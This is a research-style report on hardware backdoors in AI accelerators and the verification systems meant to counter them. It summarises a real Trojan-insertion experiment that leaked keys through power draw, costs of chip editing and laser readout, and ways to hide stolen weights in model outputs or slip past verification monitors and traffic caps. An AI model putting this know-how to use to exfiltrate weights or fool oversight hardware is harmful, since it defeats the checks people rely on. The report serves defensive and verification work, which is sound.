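An engineer designing a chip needs the foundry's kit of standard building blocks and software that can use it. Foundries usually keep their kits secret, and Flashbots reports that commercial design software costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year. But some foundries have published kits for their old processes, and free software can use these kits. The most advanced open kit Flashbots found was for a 130-nanometer process.

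Production is also much cheaper on old processes. GF180MCU PDK's *Manufacturing*, a guide to one of the open kits, explains that in a shared run, several customers put their designs on the same masks and split the cost. Europractice is a European service that organizes such runs. The table shows its published standard prices for 2026 for processes from the foundry GlobalFoundries. Some of these processes include special parts for controlling power, so they differ in more than their node.

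| Process | Price per mm² | Smallest area billed | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm, open kit | €913 | 6 mm² | €5,478 |
| 130 nm | €1,760 | 12 mm² | €21,120 |
| 55 nm | €5,170 | 9 mm² | €46,530 |
| 28 nm | €12,430 | 4 mm² | €49,720 |
| 12 nm | €27,500 | 4 mm² | €110,000 |

A lone professional could afford only the 180-nanometer run. A criminal group with up to $1 million (OC3) could afford any of the runs, so the price of a small chip is not much of an obstacle to it, even at 12 nanometers.

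Some suppliers charge even less. In wafer.space's *gf180mcu run 3*, 1,000 copies of a 4.9-square-millimeter chip cost $2,000 for early customers and $3,000 for others. Customers in its first run included a Japanese community project in which 14 novices each designed a circuit. Another customer made a processor that can run the Linux operating system.

These services let attackers make their own chips, but not alter the masks for someone else's. An attacker could use a cheap run to practice, or to make a malicious imitation of a simple part and slip it into a delivery. The imitation would have to fit the same socket and match the original's speed, which would be difficult on a 180-nanometer process for many modern parts. Osborne (2026) warns in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are slipping into global distribution channels. Most counterfeiters, however, probably want money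 rather than secrets.

Older-node chips are also made at more foundries, which gives an attacker more places to look for a willing or careless employee. Europractice's 2026 schedule, for example, includes 130-nanometer runs at GlobalFoundries, TSMC and the German institute IHP, but 7-nanometer runs only at TSMC. But having more foundries also helps a designer who distrusts one of them, because it is easier to switch to another.

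### A Trojan in a finished 65-nanometer layout

*Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) provides the best evidence on what a lone foundry employee could do. It describes a hypothetical rogue engineer who receives a customer's finished layout shortly before production. The engineer has the foundry's cell library and commercial design software, but not the designer's code or signal names.

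Perez and Pagliarini designed a 65-nanometer chip with four encryption circuits, then acted as the attacker and added a Trojan to each circuit. Two circuits used AES, the most common encryption standard, with a 128-bit key. The other two used Present, a cipher for small devices, with an 80-bit key.

After the circuit finishes encrypting, the Trojan reads the key two bits at a time and draws a different amount of power for each of the four possible values. The encrypted output stays correct, but anyone who measures the chip's supply current can read the key, in 64 steps for AES and 40 for Present.

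They inserted the Trojans through the design software's procedure for late corrections. The software took 17 minutes to reconstruct the netlist from the layout, 48 minutes to estimate the chip's speed and power use, and 6 minutes to insert all four Trojans. The total was 1 hour and 11 minutes, compared with more than five hours to lay out the original chip. The original cells filled 69 to 75 percent of the space in the four circuits, but the software made enough room by removing only filler, without moving any of them.

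A foundry then made the chip, and all 25 packaged copies worked normally. Perez and Pagliarini could tell the four power levels apart in every encryption circuit on every chip. The hardest case was the fastest AES circuit, where the software had to scatter the Trojan's cells across a crowded area. Power levels there differed by about 60 microamps of current instead of the planned 200, but were still distinct on any single chip.

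This is a stronger result than a simulation, but the 71 minutes covers only the software's running time, not the whole of a real attack. Perez and Pagliarini designed the chip themselves, so they already knew where both circuits were. They did not estimate how long an attacker would need to find the circuit that holds the key, because that depends on the attacker's expertise. They expect AES to be recognizable by its regular structure and Present to be harder to find. Their experiment also didn't test whether an employee could make the change without colleagues noticing.

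Reading the key would also be harder in practice. In the test, the researchers read eight key bits they had chosen, and they controlled the chip's clock so they could pause at each step. A real attacker would need access to the finished device to measure its current, and would probably have to keep up with a clock that someone else controlled.

The attack also depends on the chip being small. One of the Trojans drew only about 20 microwatts, one 50-millionth of the power of a 1,000-watt accelerator. In a chip that large and busy, the attacker would have as much trouble reading the key from the Trojan's power use as the defender would have noticing it, and the defender would have little chance. A foundry attacker who wanted an accelerator's keys would need another way to extract them.

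Perez and Pagliarini expect reconstructing the netlist to take longer on a larger chip. The timing and power analysis could become overwhelming on a large chip unless the attacker accepted rougher estimates. The insertion itself would take no longer, because it changes only one small area.

In this experiment, Perez and Pagliarini assume an attacker who knows chip design and works at the foundry, which corresponds to an insider in OC3. Their result supports the idea that one such person could alter an older-node chip without a team or a large budget, but not that an unskilled person could.

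### Altering or reading a chip after sale

An attacker who has the finished chip can edit it with a focused ion beam, which cuts wires and deposits metal to connect others. Chip companies use this to try out repairs on prototypes, but an attacker could use it to disconnect a security check. Older chips are easier to edit because their wires are wider, which gives the operator more room for error.

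The University of Florida charges outside companies $265.70 an hour for instruments that combine an ion beam with an electron microscope, plus $55 an hour for staff help. Ten hours with help would cost about $3,200. But these are general-purpose instruments, and precise circuit editing takes experience that few people have.

Newer chips are vulnerable too. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) notes that many experts believed such editing was no longer feasible below 20 nanometers, but reports successful edits on features smaller than 10 nanometers. EAG sells this service, so it has an interest in describing it favorably. It also offers to make hundreds of edited samples, enough to compromise a small shipment. Its customers can show it where to cut, but an attacker without the layout would first have to find the right wire.

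An attacker can also use a laser to read a chip's secrets without changing the circuit. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) estimates that the equipment costs about $100,000 to $1 million to buy, depending on the method, or $300 an hour to rent with an operator. Measurements on a practice chip took from several hours to a few days. Renting the equipment for 24 hours would cost $7,200, which a lone professional could pay, but three days would cost $21,600.

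This attack may even be easier to set up on newer chips, because the laser has to reach the transistors through the back of the silicon, and packages that leave the back accessible are more common at 20 nanometers and below. One of the FPGAs in the study needed no preparation.

### The inspector benefits too

The low cost of reading a chip also makes it cheap for defenders to check for tampering. Puschner and colleagues found every change to their 65-nanometer chip. At the pace of that test, photographing the gates of a whole 4.9-square-millimeter chip would take about 61 hours and cost roughly $7,500 at Florida's rates. Checking the wiring as well would cost several times more, because the laboratory would have to photograph every layer.

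Older-node chips are cheap enough to destroy when inspecting them. The random sample of 299 chips would cost about $2,400 at wafer.space's standard price of $8 for its largest chip, compared with $9 million for H100s. The main expense would be microscope time, at more than $2 million for 299 of the smaller chips. An inspector looking only for altered masks could use far fewer chips.

Open design kits also help inspectors because they let a chip company publish its layout, which anyone with a microscope can then compare with the chip. Flashbots explains that confidentiality agreements for closed kits prevent this, even if the company wants to publish. A rogue foundry employee could study the published layout too, but would know that outsiders could check the chip for changes.

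These advantages help only if someone uses them. Perez and Pagliarini say that taking their chip apart would probably expose the Trojan, because it is fairly large and connects to many wires, but that the industry doesn't normally do this. A buyer is even less likely to pay for a laboratory examination of a controller that costs a few dollars.

### Has anyone measured the difference between nodes?

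No published study seems to have compared how hard the same attack is on different nodes. The closest work is by Dorschel and colleagues, who measured how hard swapped cells were to detect with an electron microscope on four processes. Avoiding detection is only one part of an attack, and it was harder on the older chips because their libraries had fewer pairs of cells that looked identical.

The trend among the older processes was less clear, since the 90-nanometer library had an identical pair and the 65-nanometer one had none. Dorschel and colleagues also cite another team's study that found none in a 55-nanometer library. The sample is small, so these differences may reflect the choices of the engineers who drew the cells as much as the node.

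Comparing separate experiments doesn't settle the question either, because they differ in more than the manufacturing process. Attackers in Knechtel and colleagues' contest put in 1,080 hours of work on 7-nanometer layouts that experts had hardened, while Perez and Pagliarini needed 71 minutes of computer time on ordinary 65-nanometer layouts. A fair test would have the same teams insert the same Trojan into the same design on several processes, and would include the search for the target.

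The table therefore relies heavily on inference. The design-stage experiments used readable code or FPGAs, so they provide more evidence about small designs than about any particular node.

| Attacker and stage | Older-node chip | Leading-edge chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Amateur or lone professional (OC1–OC2)** | | |
| Design | Experiment: beginners wrote working Trojans with AI, for small designs whose code they already had | Inference: the same skills might do, but the attacker must reach the code and get past reviewers |
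| Foundry | Inference: out of reach without an insider or access to the files | Inference: the same |
| After sale | Inference from rental prices: can pay for a few hours of reading or editing, but needs expert help | Inference: editing the chip is out of reach; attacking a simpler part of the server may not be |
| **Insider or criminal group (OC3)** | | |
| Design | Experiment: a few dozen extra lines of code gave an attacker full control of a small processor | Inference: at least as easy to hide in a much larger design |
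| Foundry | Experiment: Perez and Pagliarini's Trojan and A2 both worked in real 65 nm chips | Experiment for 7 nm layout files; inference for actual production |
| After sale | Inference: can afford the equipment and the experts | Experiment: devices costing under $1,000 exposed keys on modern servers; inference: editing the accelerator itself would be very hard |
| **Leading state (OC4–OC5)** | | |
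| Design | Inference: possible | Inference: possible, and easier if the designer cooperates |
| Foundry | Inference: possible | Inference: probably possible with a willing foundry |
| After sale | Inference: possible | Inference from EAG Laboratories' report: possible for a limited number of chips |

The node probably matters most to a foundry insider who wants to steal a key, because a small chip has fewer places to search and less electrical noise to obscure the stolen data. It matters least at the design stage, where the attacker works with code and the design software adapts the circuit to the company's chosen process.

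### Reaching the accelerator through a simpler chip

An accelerator shares its server with many simpler chips, including the baseboard management controller (BMC), power controllers, and sometimes a separate security chip. These may use older nodes because they do little computing and gain less from the newest process. An attacker who can't alter a GPU may be able to alter or replace one of these chips.

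What the attacker gains depends on the chip.

- A BMC can restart the server and often install firmware, so it offers the widest access. Eclypsium's attack, apparently on unaltered chips, gives an idea of the possible damage.
- A power controller handles no model data, but it could shut the accelerator down, damage it or make it miscalculate by supplying the wrong voltage.
- A security chip that checks firmware at startup could approve a malicious version. If the accelerator also checks the firmware's signature itself, the attacker would still need the manufacturer's signing key.
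- A monitoring device could send false reports. Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers so that governments can check compliance with rules on AI. A Prover who could secretly alter that hardware might not need to touch the accelerators at all.

Like any implant on the board, these chips can't directly read traffic inside the GPU's package or sign an attestation with a key that never leaves the GPU. A server that gives its supporting chips few privileges is therefore much less exposed than one that lets the BMC or a network processor write to main memory.

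Replacing a security chip with an imitation is harder than replacing a power controller, because the imitation also needs a valid key. The attacker could try to read a key from a genuine chip with a laser. A stolen key would let the attacker impersonate only one chip if every chip has its own key, but any chip in the product line if they all share one.

An attacker with little skill would probably start with a supporting chip's firmware, which requires no laboratory to alter and may be reachable over the network. Altering the silicon makes more sense for someone who handles the hardware before delivery, or who wants the backdoor to survive a firmware update. An insider at a company that makes a popular controller would have the widest reach, and could put a backdoor into servers from many manufacturers, next to accelerators that the insider could never have altered directly.

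## Can a chip be used safely if it cannot be verified?

Buyers who can't verify that an accelerator is free of backdoors can try to have it made under conditions they trust, or they can design the rest of the system to limit the harm a backdoor could do. Trusted manufacturing suits small security chips much better than leading-edge accelerators. Designing the system to limit harm is more promising for accelerators, but most of these designs are new and only partly built.

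### Trusted foundries

A government can order sensitive chips from a foundry that it controls or has vetted. This removes the danger that the foundry will alter the layout, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the design code, a circuit block bought from another company, or a design tool. The designer still has to reveal the layout, but only to a foundry that the government trusts.

The main drawback of making chips locally is worse performance. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) counted only 13 top-end foundries, in five countries. India's foundry technology was 25 years behind the leaders, and the paper estimated that its chips were about 100 million times worse, measured by area multiplied by energy use, which no AI company could accept. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* rejects local manufacture as a long-term answer because it is inefficient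 and trusted staff don't guarantee security.

A national foundry also reassures only its own country. A chip that the US government trusts because Americans made it may worry China for the same reason.

### Production watched by both sides

Rival governments could instead supervise a factory together. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how this might work for a small security processor that monitors an AI chip. Each major bloc would keep a representative in the factory, which would also have cameras and strict access controls. Some machines might be locked to the processor's design unless an international official approved another. An organization other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and the chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging.

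Inspectors would also test about one in 1,000 finished devices much more thoroughly, and image at least some of them. If 1,000 devices were altered, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. With about 3,000 altered devices, the chance would reach 95 percent. A single altered device would escape the sample 99.9 percent of the time, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model. They therefore propose giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that a cheater could not arrange to buy the altered ones.

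Joint supervision covers tampering at the foundry and, if the observers follow the chips, during packaging, testing and delivery. It doesn't reveal a backdoor in the approved design. If the design is open, the only secrets observers could learn are the factory's methods, and an older factory has fewer worth stealing. To supervise production of a leading-edge accelerator, foreign observers would need access to TSMC's most advanced plants and probably to NVIDIA's layout.

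### Open designs for the root of trust

Caliptra, like OpenTitan, is an open-source project for a root of trust. Aarne and Petrie expect patient, public review to produce a more secure chip than a company rushing to beat its competitors would. The accelerator's designer would also give away little by publishing the root of trust, because it is a small part of the chip. However, the designer would have to reveal how that part connects to the rest, to show that it isn't a decoy.

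An open design makes it much harder to add a hidden circuit, but a subtle weakness can still go unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie point to suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the chip together from the start and justify every choice to each other, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out.

If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own security processor to the same specification. The device would work only while the processors' outputs matched. A country outside both blocs could trust the pair as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra processor might raise the cost of security from 5 percent of the AI chip's cost to 10 percent. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need protection that both sides trust.

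In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya says researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system", and recommends that researchers largely give up on mutually trusted accelerators and build systems that don't need them.

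### Keeping the trigger from working

A backdoor that needs a trigger does no harm if the trigger never reaches it. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* proposes blocking triggers with small protective circuits, which a trusted engineer adds after everyone else has finished the design.

One of these circuits regularly cuts the power to each untrusted block. Each reset comes before the block has run for as long as a validation test, so a 40-bit countdown would restart each time and never finish. Data the block needs to continue its work has to be stored elsewhere during the reset.

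Another circuit disguises the block's inputs so that a secret trigger value never reaches the block in its original form. For example, if a block squares numbers, the circuit can multiply the input *x* by a random number *y*. The block returns (*xy*)<sup>2</sup>, and the circuit divides this by *y*<sup>2</sup> to get *x*<sup>2</sup>. This works only for operations with a suitable mathematical structure.

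These circuits protect a chip company from its own suppliers and staff. They offer little protection from the foundry, which could remove or bypass them, and a buyer can't add them to a finished GPU.

### Checking a large chip with a small one

Wahby and colleagues proposed a way to use a fast chip from an untrusted foundry without assuming its answers are correct. The fast chip produces a proof with each answer, and a slower chip from a trusted, older foundry checks the proof. An ordinary processor made before hardware Trojans were a concern could also check it.

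The method treats the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip sends random challenges about the last layer, and each response commits the fast chip to a claim about the layer before. This continues back to the original input, where the trusted chip can check the final claim directly. To hide a wrong result, the fast chip would have to keep its responses consistent without having the next challenge in advance.

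The chance that a wrong answer passes is at most (log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 5*d* log<sub>2</sub> *G*) / *p*, where *m* is the number of outputs, *d* the number of layers, *G* the number of operations in each layer and *p* a large prime number. With 20 layers of 32,768 operations, 32,768 outputs and a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, this is less than one in a quadrillion. The limit holds no matter how much computing power the untrusted chip has or what method it uses to produce a wrong answer.

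The difficulty is that producing a proof takes far more work than the calculation itself, at least 100,000 times as much in earlier systems. Wahby and colleagues reduced this work and took advantage of the gap between old and new manufacturing processes. Their goal was for the pair of chips to be more efficient than a trusted chip doing the whole job alone. In their models of the finished design, the pair met this goal only if the foundries' processes were more than a decade apart and the calculation had tens of thousands of suitable operations. Under those conditions, the pair did about two to three times better than the trusted chip on one common mathematical task and about twice as well on another.

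The savings apply only to a narrow class of calculations. They must use whole numbers that wrap around at *p*, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, and they can include only a few comparisons or memory lookups. The trusted chip also needs a regular supply of precomputed data, which the operator receives on a hard drive.

The proof exposes wrong answers from any source, including Trojans that no inspector could find, but it doesn't prevent leaks. Wahby and colleagues assume that the fast chip is isolated from everything except the trusted one. This isolation also requires protection against hidden signals through the power supply.

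A checker can also be simple enough for people to review. Cankaya describes TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back the processor's output until the results agree. The prototype sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which Cankaya considers suitable for formal verification.

### Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication

Accelerators mostly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Freivalds' test can check a multiplication without repeating it.

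Suppose an untrusted accelerator multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. A trusted chip then picks a list *r* of *n* random zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by that product, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> operations, so the check takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup>. The standard way to multiply two matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup>. At *n* = 8,192, the check takes about 200 million operations and the multiplication takes about 550 billion, roughly 2,700 times as many.

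If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* contains at least one nonzero number. When the trusted chip calculates the corresponding row of *Dr*, it multiplies this number by a random 0 or 1 and adds the other terms. Whatever the other terms add up to, at most one of the two choices can make the total zero, so a wrong result passes with probability at most one half.

With a new random list each time, 20 checks reduce the probability of missing an error to at most (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million. Together they still take 137 times fewer operations than the multiplication. The accelerator must return *C* before it has access to the lists, because otherwise it could produce errors that cancel out.

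Reading the matrices is harder for a small trusted chip than doing the arithmetic. At two bytes per number, the three matrices occupy about 400 megabytes. An accelerator that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could finish the multiplication in about a millisecond. To keep up, the trusted chip would have to read about 370 gigabytes a second, far more than a simple chip made with an older manufacturing process can read. It could instead check a random sample of the multiplications.

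### Why rounding weakens the test

Freivalds' test assumes exact arithmetic, but AI accelerators round their results, often to 16 bits or fewer. The rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, so two untampered chips can return slightly different answers. Because *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* will rarely match exactly, the trusted chip has to allow for small differences, and an attacker can hide small errors among them.

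As a rough calculation, suppose all the numbers in *C* are about the same size and each has a typical rounding error of 0.2 percent. Each number in *Cr* is the sum of about 4,096 of them, so if the errors are independent, their total is typically √4,096 = 64 times a single error, or about 13 percent of one number in *C*. An attacker could therefore change one number in a row by around 10 percent without detection. Repeating the check helps little, because the trusted chip has to allow a similar margin each time.

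The test would still catch severe damage, such as the single flipped bit that made a weight 65,536 times larger. It would be much less reliable against someone who makes small changes to influence a model's answers or hide stolen data in them.

Developers can avoid the problem by converting a model to whole numbers, possibly with little loss of quality. Cankaya cites results in which perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. But checking the converted model does not verify the rounded calculation that customers receive.

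Zero-knowledge proofs take the same approach further by letting a company prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the model's weights. In one experiment that Cankaya describes, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). At full speed, the GPU could process them in about 0.2 seconds, so the proof took about 4,000 times as long. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that almost every proof system able to handle large language models runs on GPUs, which may themselves have backdoors. A backdoored GPU can't make a false proof pass, but it can still leak the weights.

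### Chips from different suppliers

A system can also use several untrusted chips, chosen so that no single attacker is likely to control them all. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a system of this kind built for cryptographic keys. Its circuit board holds 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, and the chips in each group come from different manufacturers.

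The chips in a group create a key together, but none ever holds the whole key. Each picks a random secret share and sends the others a fingerprint of the matching public value. They exchange the public values only after all the fingerprints have arrived. Otherwise, a malicious chip could wait for the others' values and choose its own to produce a key that the attacker knows. To decrypt or sign a message, each chip does part of the calculation with its own share, and the computer that made the request combines the parts. This added less than 1 percent to the time for either task.

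Myst keeps a key secret as long as at least one chip in a group of three has no backdoor. If each chip independently had a 10 percent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that all three had one would be 0.1 percent. Myst also combines random numbers from all three chips, so a weakened generator like the one Becker and colleagues designed would do no harm as long as another chip's generator worked properly.

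That calculation assumes the chips are compromised independently of one another. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that one foundry or block supplier has compromised all three chips. The group's risk is then at least 2 percent, about 20 times higher than before, and adding more chips from the same supplier won't reduce it.

Myst performs cryptographic operations and can't run an AI model. It could protect the master key for a company's encrypted weights, but the accelerator would still need the decrypted weights to run the model.

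For AI work, an operator could run the same calculation on accelerators from two companies and compare the answers, at roughly double the cost. Cankaya describes a system called Verde that controls the order of additions so that different NVIDIA GPUs give identical results. A comparison catches corrupted answers unless both chips make the same mistake. Wahby and colleagues warn that foundries might collude to arrange this because there are so few advanced foundries. Rival chip designers may also use the same foundry.

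Duplication makes leaks more likely, because a second chip has the weights and could send them out. Myst avoids this by dividing the secret instead of copying it, but nobody has made that practical for a large model at normal speed.

### Repeating samples on trusted machines

An inspector can discourage cheating by rerunning only part of an accelerator's declared work. Scher and Thiergart consider doing this in a data center that both sides trust, but call such a facility "a tall order". Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think a jointly verified data center, together with simple monitoring hardware at other sites, could be possible within a few years of serious effort.

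Cankaya's 2026 design tries to avoid the need for a facility whose chips both sides trust.

1. Devices on the network cables calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving the Prover's AI servers. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and the Prover keeps the data.
2. The Verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random.
3. The Prover sends the matching data to three small clusters inside its own building. The Prover trusts one cluster, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each has its own supply chain and no outside connection.
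4. Each cluster repeats the work and checks whether it followed the rules. The verdict leaves the building only if all three agree.

A cluster's owner may still have to use accelerators it doesn't trust. Cankaya therefore has a small trusted device control each one. The device gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer that the Prover claimed, because a malicious accelerator could copy it. The device then compares the accelerator's answer with the claimed one itself.

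Rounding is a problem here too, because an honest rerun might not match the original. Cankaya proposes that the Prover record everything that affects the rounding: the hardware type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests ran together. A program can then imitate the original rounding on different hardware. Cankaya demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but hasn't yet made the program fast.

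Checking random samples works well against frequent cheating. By the formula used for sampling chips, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation that affects 1 percent of the work, however large the data center is. Even with zkLLM's slow proofs, one A100 could do 300 checks of the size tested in that experiment in under three days. But a Trojan that changes one answer in a million would escape 300 checks 99.97 percent of the time. This method is therefore better for enforcing rules on large AI projects than for protecting against a rare, targeted trigger.

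Whether a rerun exposes a Trojan also depends on the hardware used. The Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues built counts inputs, so its counter would probably be at a different point during the rerun and the answers would differ. A Trojan that responds to a particular input would give the same wrong answer on a second copy of the same chip, so only a rerun on a chip without that Trojan would expose it.

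The clusters create a new risk for the Prover, because equipment from the Verifier's side handles the Prover's weights and customers' data. Even a deliberate disagreement between clusters could leak one bit of information. Cankaya proposes limiting these disagreements and investigating if a cluster exceeds the limit. Investigators would have to distinguish cheating from ordinary hardware errors.

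### Limiting what leaves the data center

An attacker can't use a backdoor to steal a model if the data center never lets that much data out. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's security measures include such limits. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model to nearly 12 days, but it wouldn't protect a cryptographic key, which is small enough to leak in under a second.

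#### Data hidden in a model's answers

The data center still has to send answers to customers, and a compromised server could hide stolen weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes treating a token as suspicious if the model would almost never have produced it, even allowing for the normal effects of rounding. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (ICML 2026) develops the idea for two parties who don't trust each other's hardware. The better a permitted calculation predicts the answers, the less data can be hidden in them.

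Checks that limit an attacker's choice of tokens could greatly slow data theft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU running a large model produces up to about 10,000 tokens a second, so a rack of 72 would produce up to about 720,000. If an attacker could choose every token freely and hide two bytes of stolen data in each, the rack could leak a terabyte in about eight days. If the checks let the attacker hide only one bit in every 100 tokens, the same theft would take about 35 years. An attacker with many racks could work faster.

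#### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A sender can also hide data in the details of network traffic, such as the exact time a packet leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to remove these hiding places by changing the timing of packets and overwriting the parts of their headers that a sender can choose freely.

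Some of those header values must be random for security reasons, and whoever picked them could use them to send a message. The Prover's and Verifier's devices therefore choose them together. Each device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also sends the Verifier a hash of the contents. A simple glass splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can confirm that the Verifier receives only correct hashes.

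Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, other groups, including Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, have built simpler devices that copy traffic from network cables.

The gateway can't stop signals that bypass the cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and surprise inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent of the AI cluster's price. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them, and keys could still leak at that speed.

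The gateway also leaves customers' requests unchanged, so a trigger hidden in a question or an image would still reach the chip.

#### A prototype cap on traffic between servers

Limits inside a data center can also show what its chips are doing, even if nobody trusts the chips' own reports. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while those that answer customers' questions can work almost independently.

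Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting traffic between servers to 1 megabyte a second. They measured the traffic between two servers, each with two A100 GPUs. Training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte a second in one test and 2 to 3 in others. Answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model at the start exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception.

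They also tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers exchange updates only occasionally. It reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending that much at 1 megabyte a second would still take 28 hours, so they concluded that the limit was effective against DiLoCo. Better methods of this kind could eventually make the limit useless.

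The prototype relied on software running on the servers it monitored, and a backdoor could feed that software false figures. A separate device that physically limits the traffic would be more convincing. Amodo built a version in 2026 using data processing units, but Eclypsium's researchers got into a server's memory through the same type of component.

### A sealed box with its own monitor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which puts each accelerator and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, record what the accelerator is doing and sign reports for a Verifier. Several accelerators could share one enclosure.

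If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. The circuit could also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. The circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

FlexHEG addresses leaks, false reports and physical tampering together. Its guarantee processor would encrypt any copy of the weights for an approved recipient, so the accelerator could not send a readable copy to an outsider. The accelerator might still leak information slowly by varying when it transmits data or how much power it draws. The guarantee processor also cannot verify the accelerator's answers without a separate check such as Freivalds' test.

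The design requires trust in a small guarantee processor instead of a much larger chip. A backdoor in that processor would defeat the system, so Aarne and Petrie want open designs, supervised factories and perhaps processors from rival blocs. The enclosure may be harder to get right. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build one that reliably resists the most capable states, and so also relies on guards, cameras and inspections. Baker and colleagues list suitable tamper-proof enclosures as an unsolved research problem.

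In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version of the idea in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The 2026 prototypes test parts of the idea, such as copying and limiting network traffic, but none combines a guarantee processor with an enclosure that resists tampering by a state.

### Which effects does each method stop?

| Method | Leaks | Wrong answers | False reports | What defeats it |
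|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trusted chip checks the answers | No, unless it also controls all outgoing data | Yes for exact arithmetic; large errors only with rounding | Only about the calculations it checks | A backdoor in the trusted chip, or errors within the rounding margin |
| Keys divided between suppliers (Myst) | Yes, for the key | Partly, for key generation and random numbers | Makes it harder to forge signatures | Backdoors in every chip of a group, for example through a shared supplier |
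| Samples repeated on trusted machines | Only data hidden in the answers it checks | Frequent ones | Frequent ones | Rare triggers, or the same flaw in both sets of machines |
| Limits on outgoing data | Weights, but not keys | No | Only about activities that need heavy traffic | Channels that bypass the limit, many slow leaks at once, or training that needs less traffic |
| Sealed enclosure with a monitor (FlexHEG) | Mostly | No, without a separate check | Yes, if the monitor is sound | A backdoor in the monitor, or a way through the enclosure |

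### A shutdown is still possible

None of these checks can restore a chip that a backdoor has disabled. A trusted checker can reject a wrong answer and notice a missing one, but it is too slow to replace the chip. Wahby and colleagues say the operator may need a fail-safe in case the fast chip does not respond. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* also acknowledges that an attacker who gets past its other defenses could still make the system unavailable.

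Some of the defenses create new ways to cause a shutdown. If a device locks whenever two rival processors disagree, a backdoor in either processor can lock the device. In Myst, one uncooperative chip can block its group of three, although other groups can hold shares of the same key and continue. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its accelerator unless it received an update about every three months. Whoever controlled the updates could withhold them to disable the chips.

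Regular power resets can defeat a backdoor triggered by a simple timer, but a public AI service can't block every hidden command. Its operator can limit the damage by buying accelerators from more than one designer and keeping enough spare capacity for the most important work. The accelerators would also need separate sources for their memory, power controllers and firmware, because a backdoor in a shared part could stop them all.
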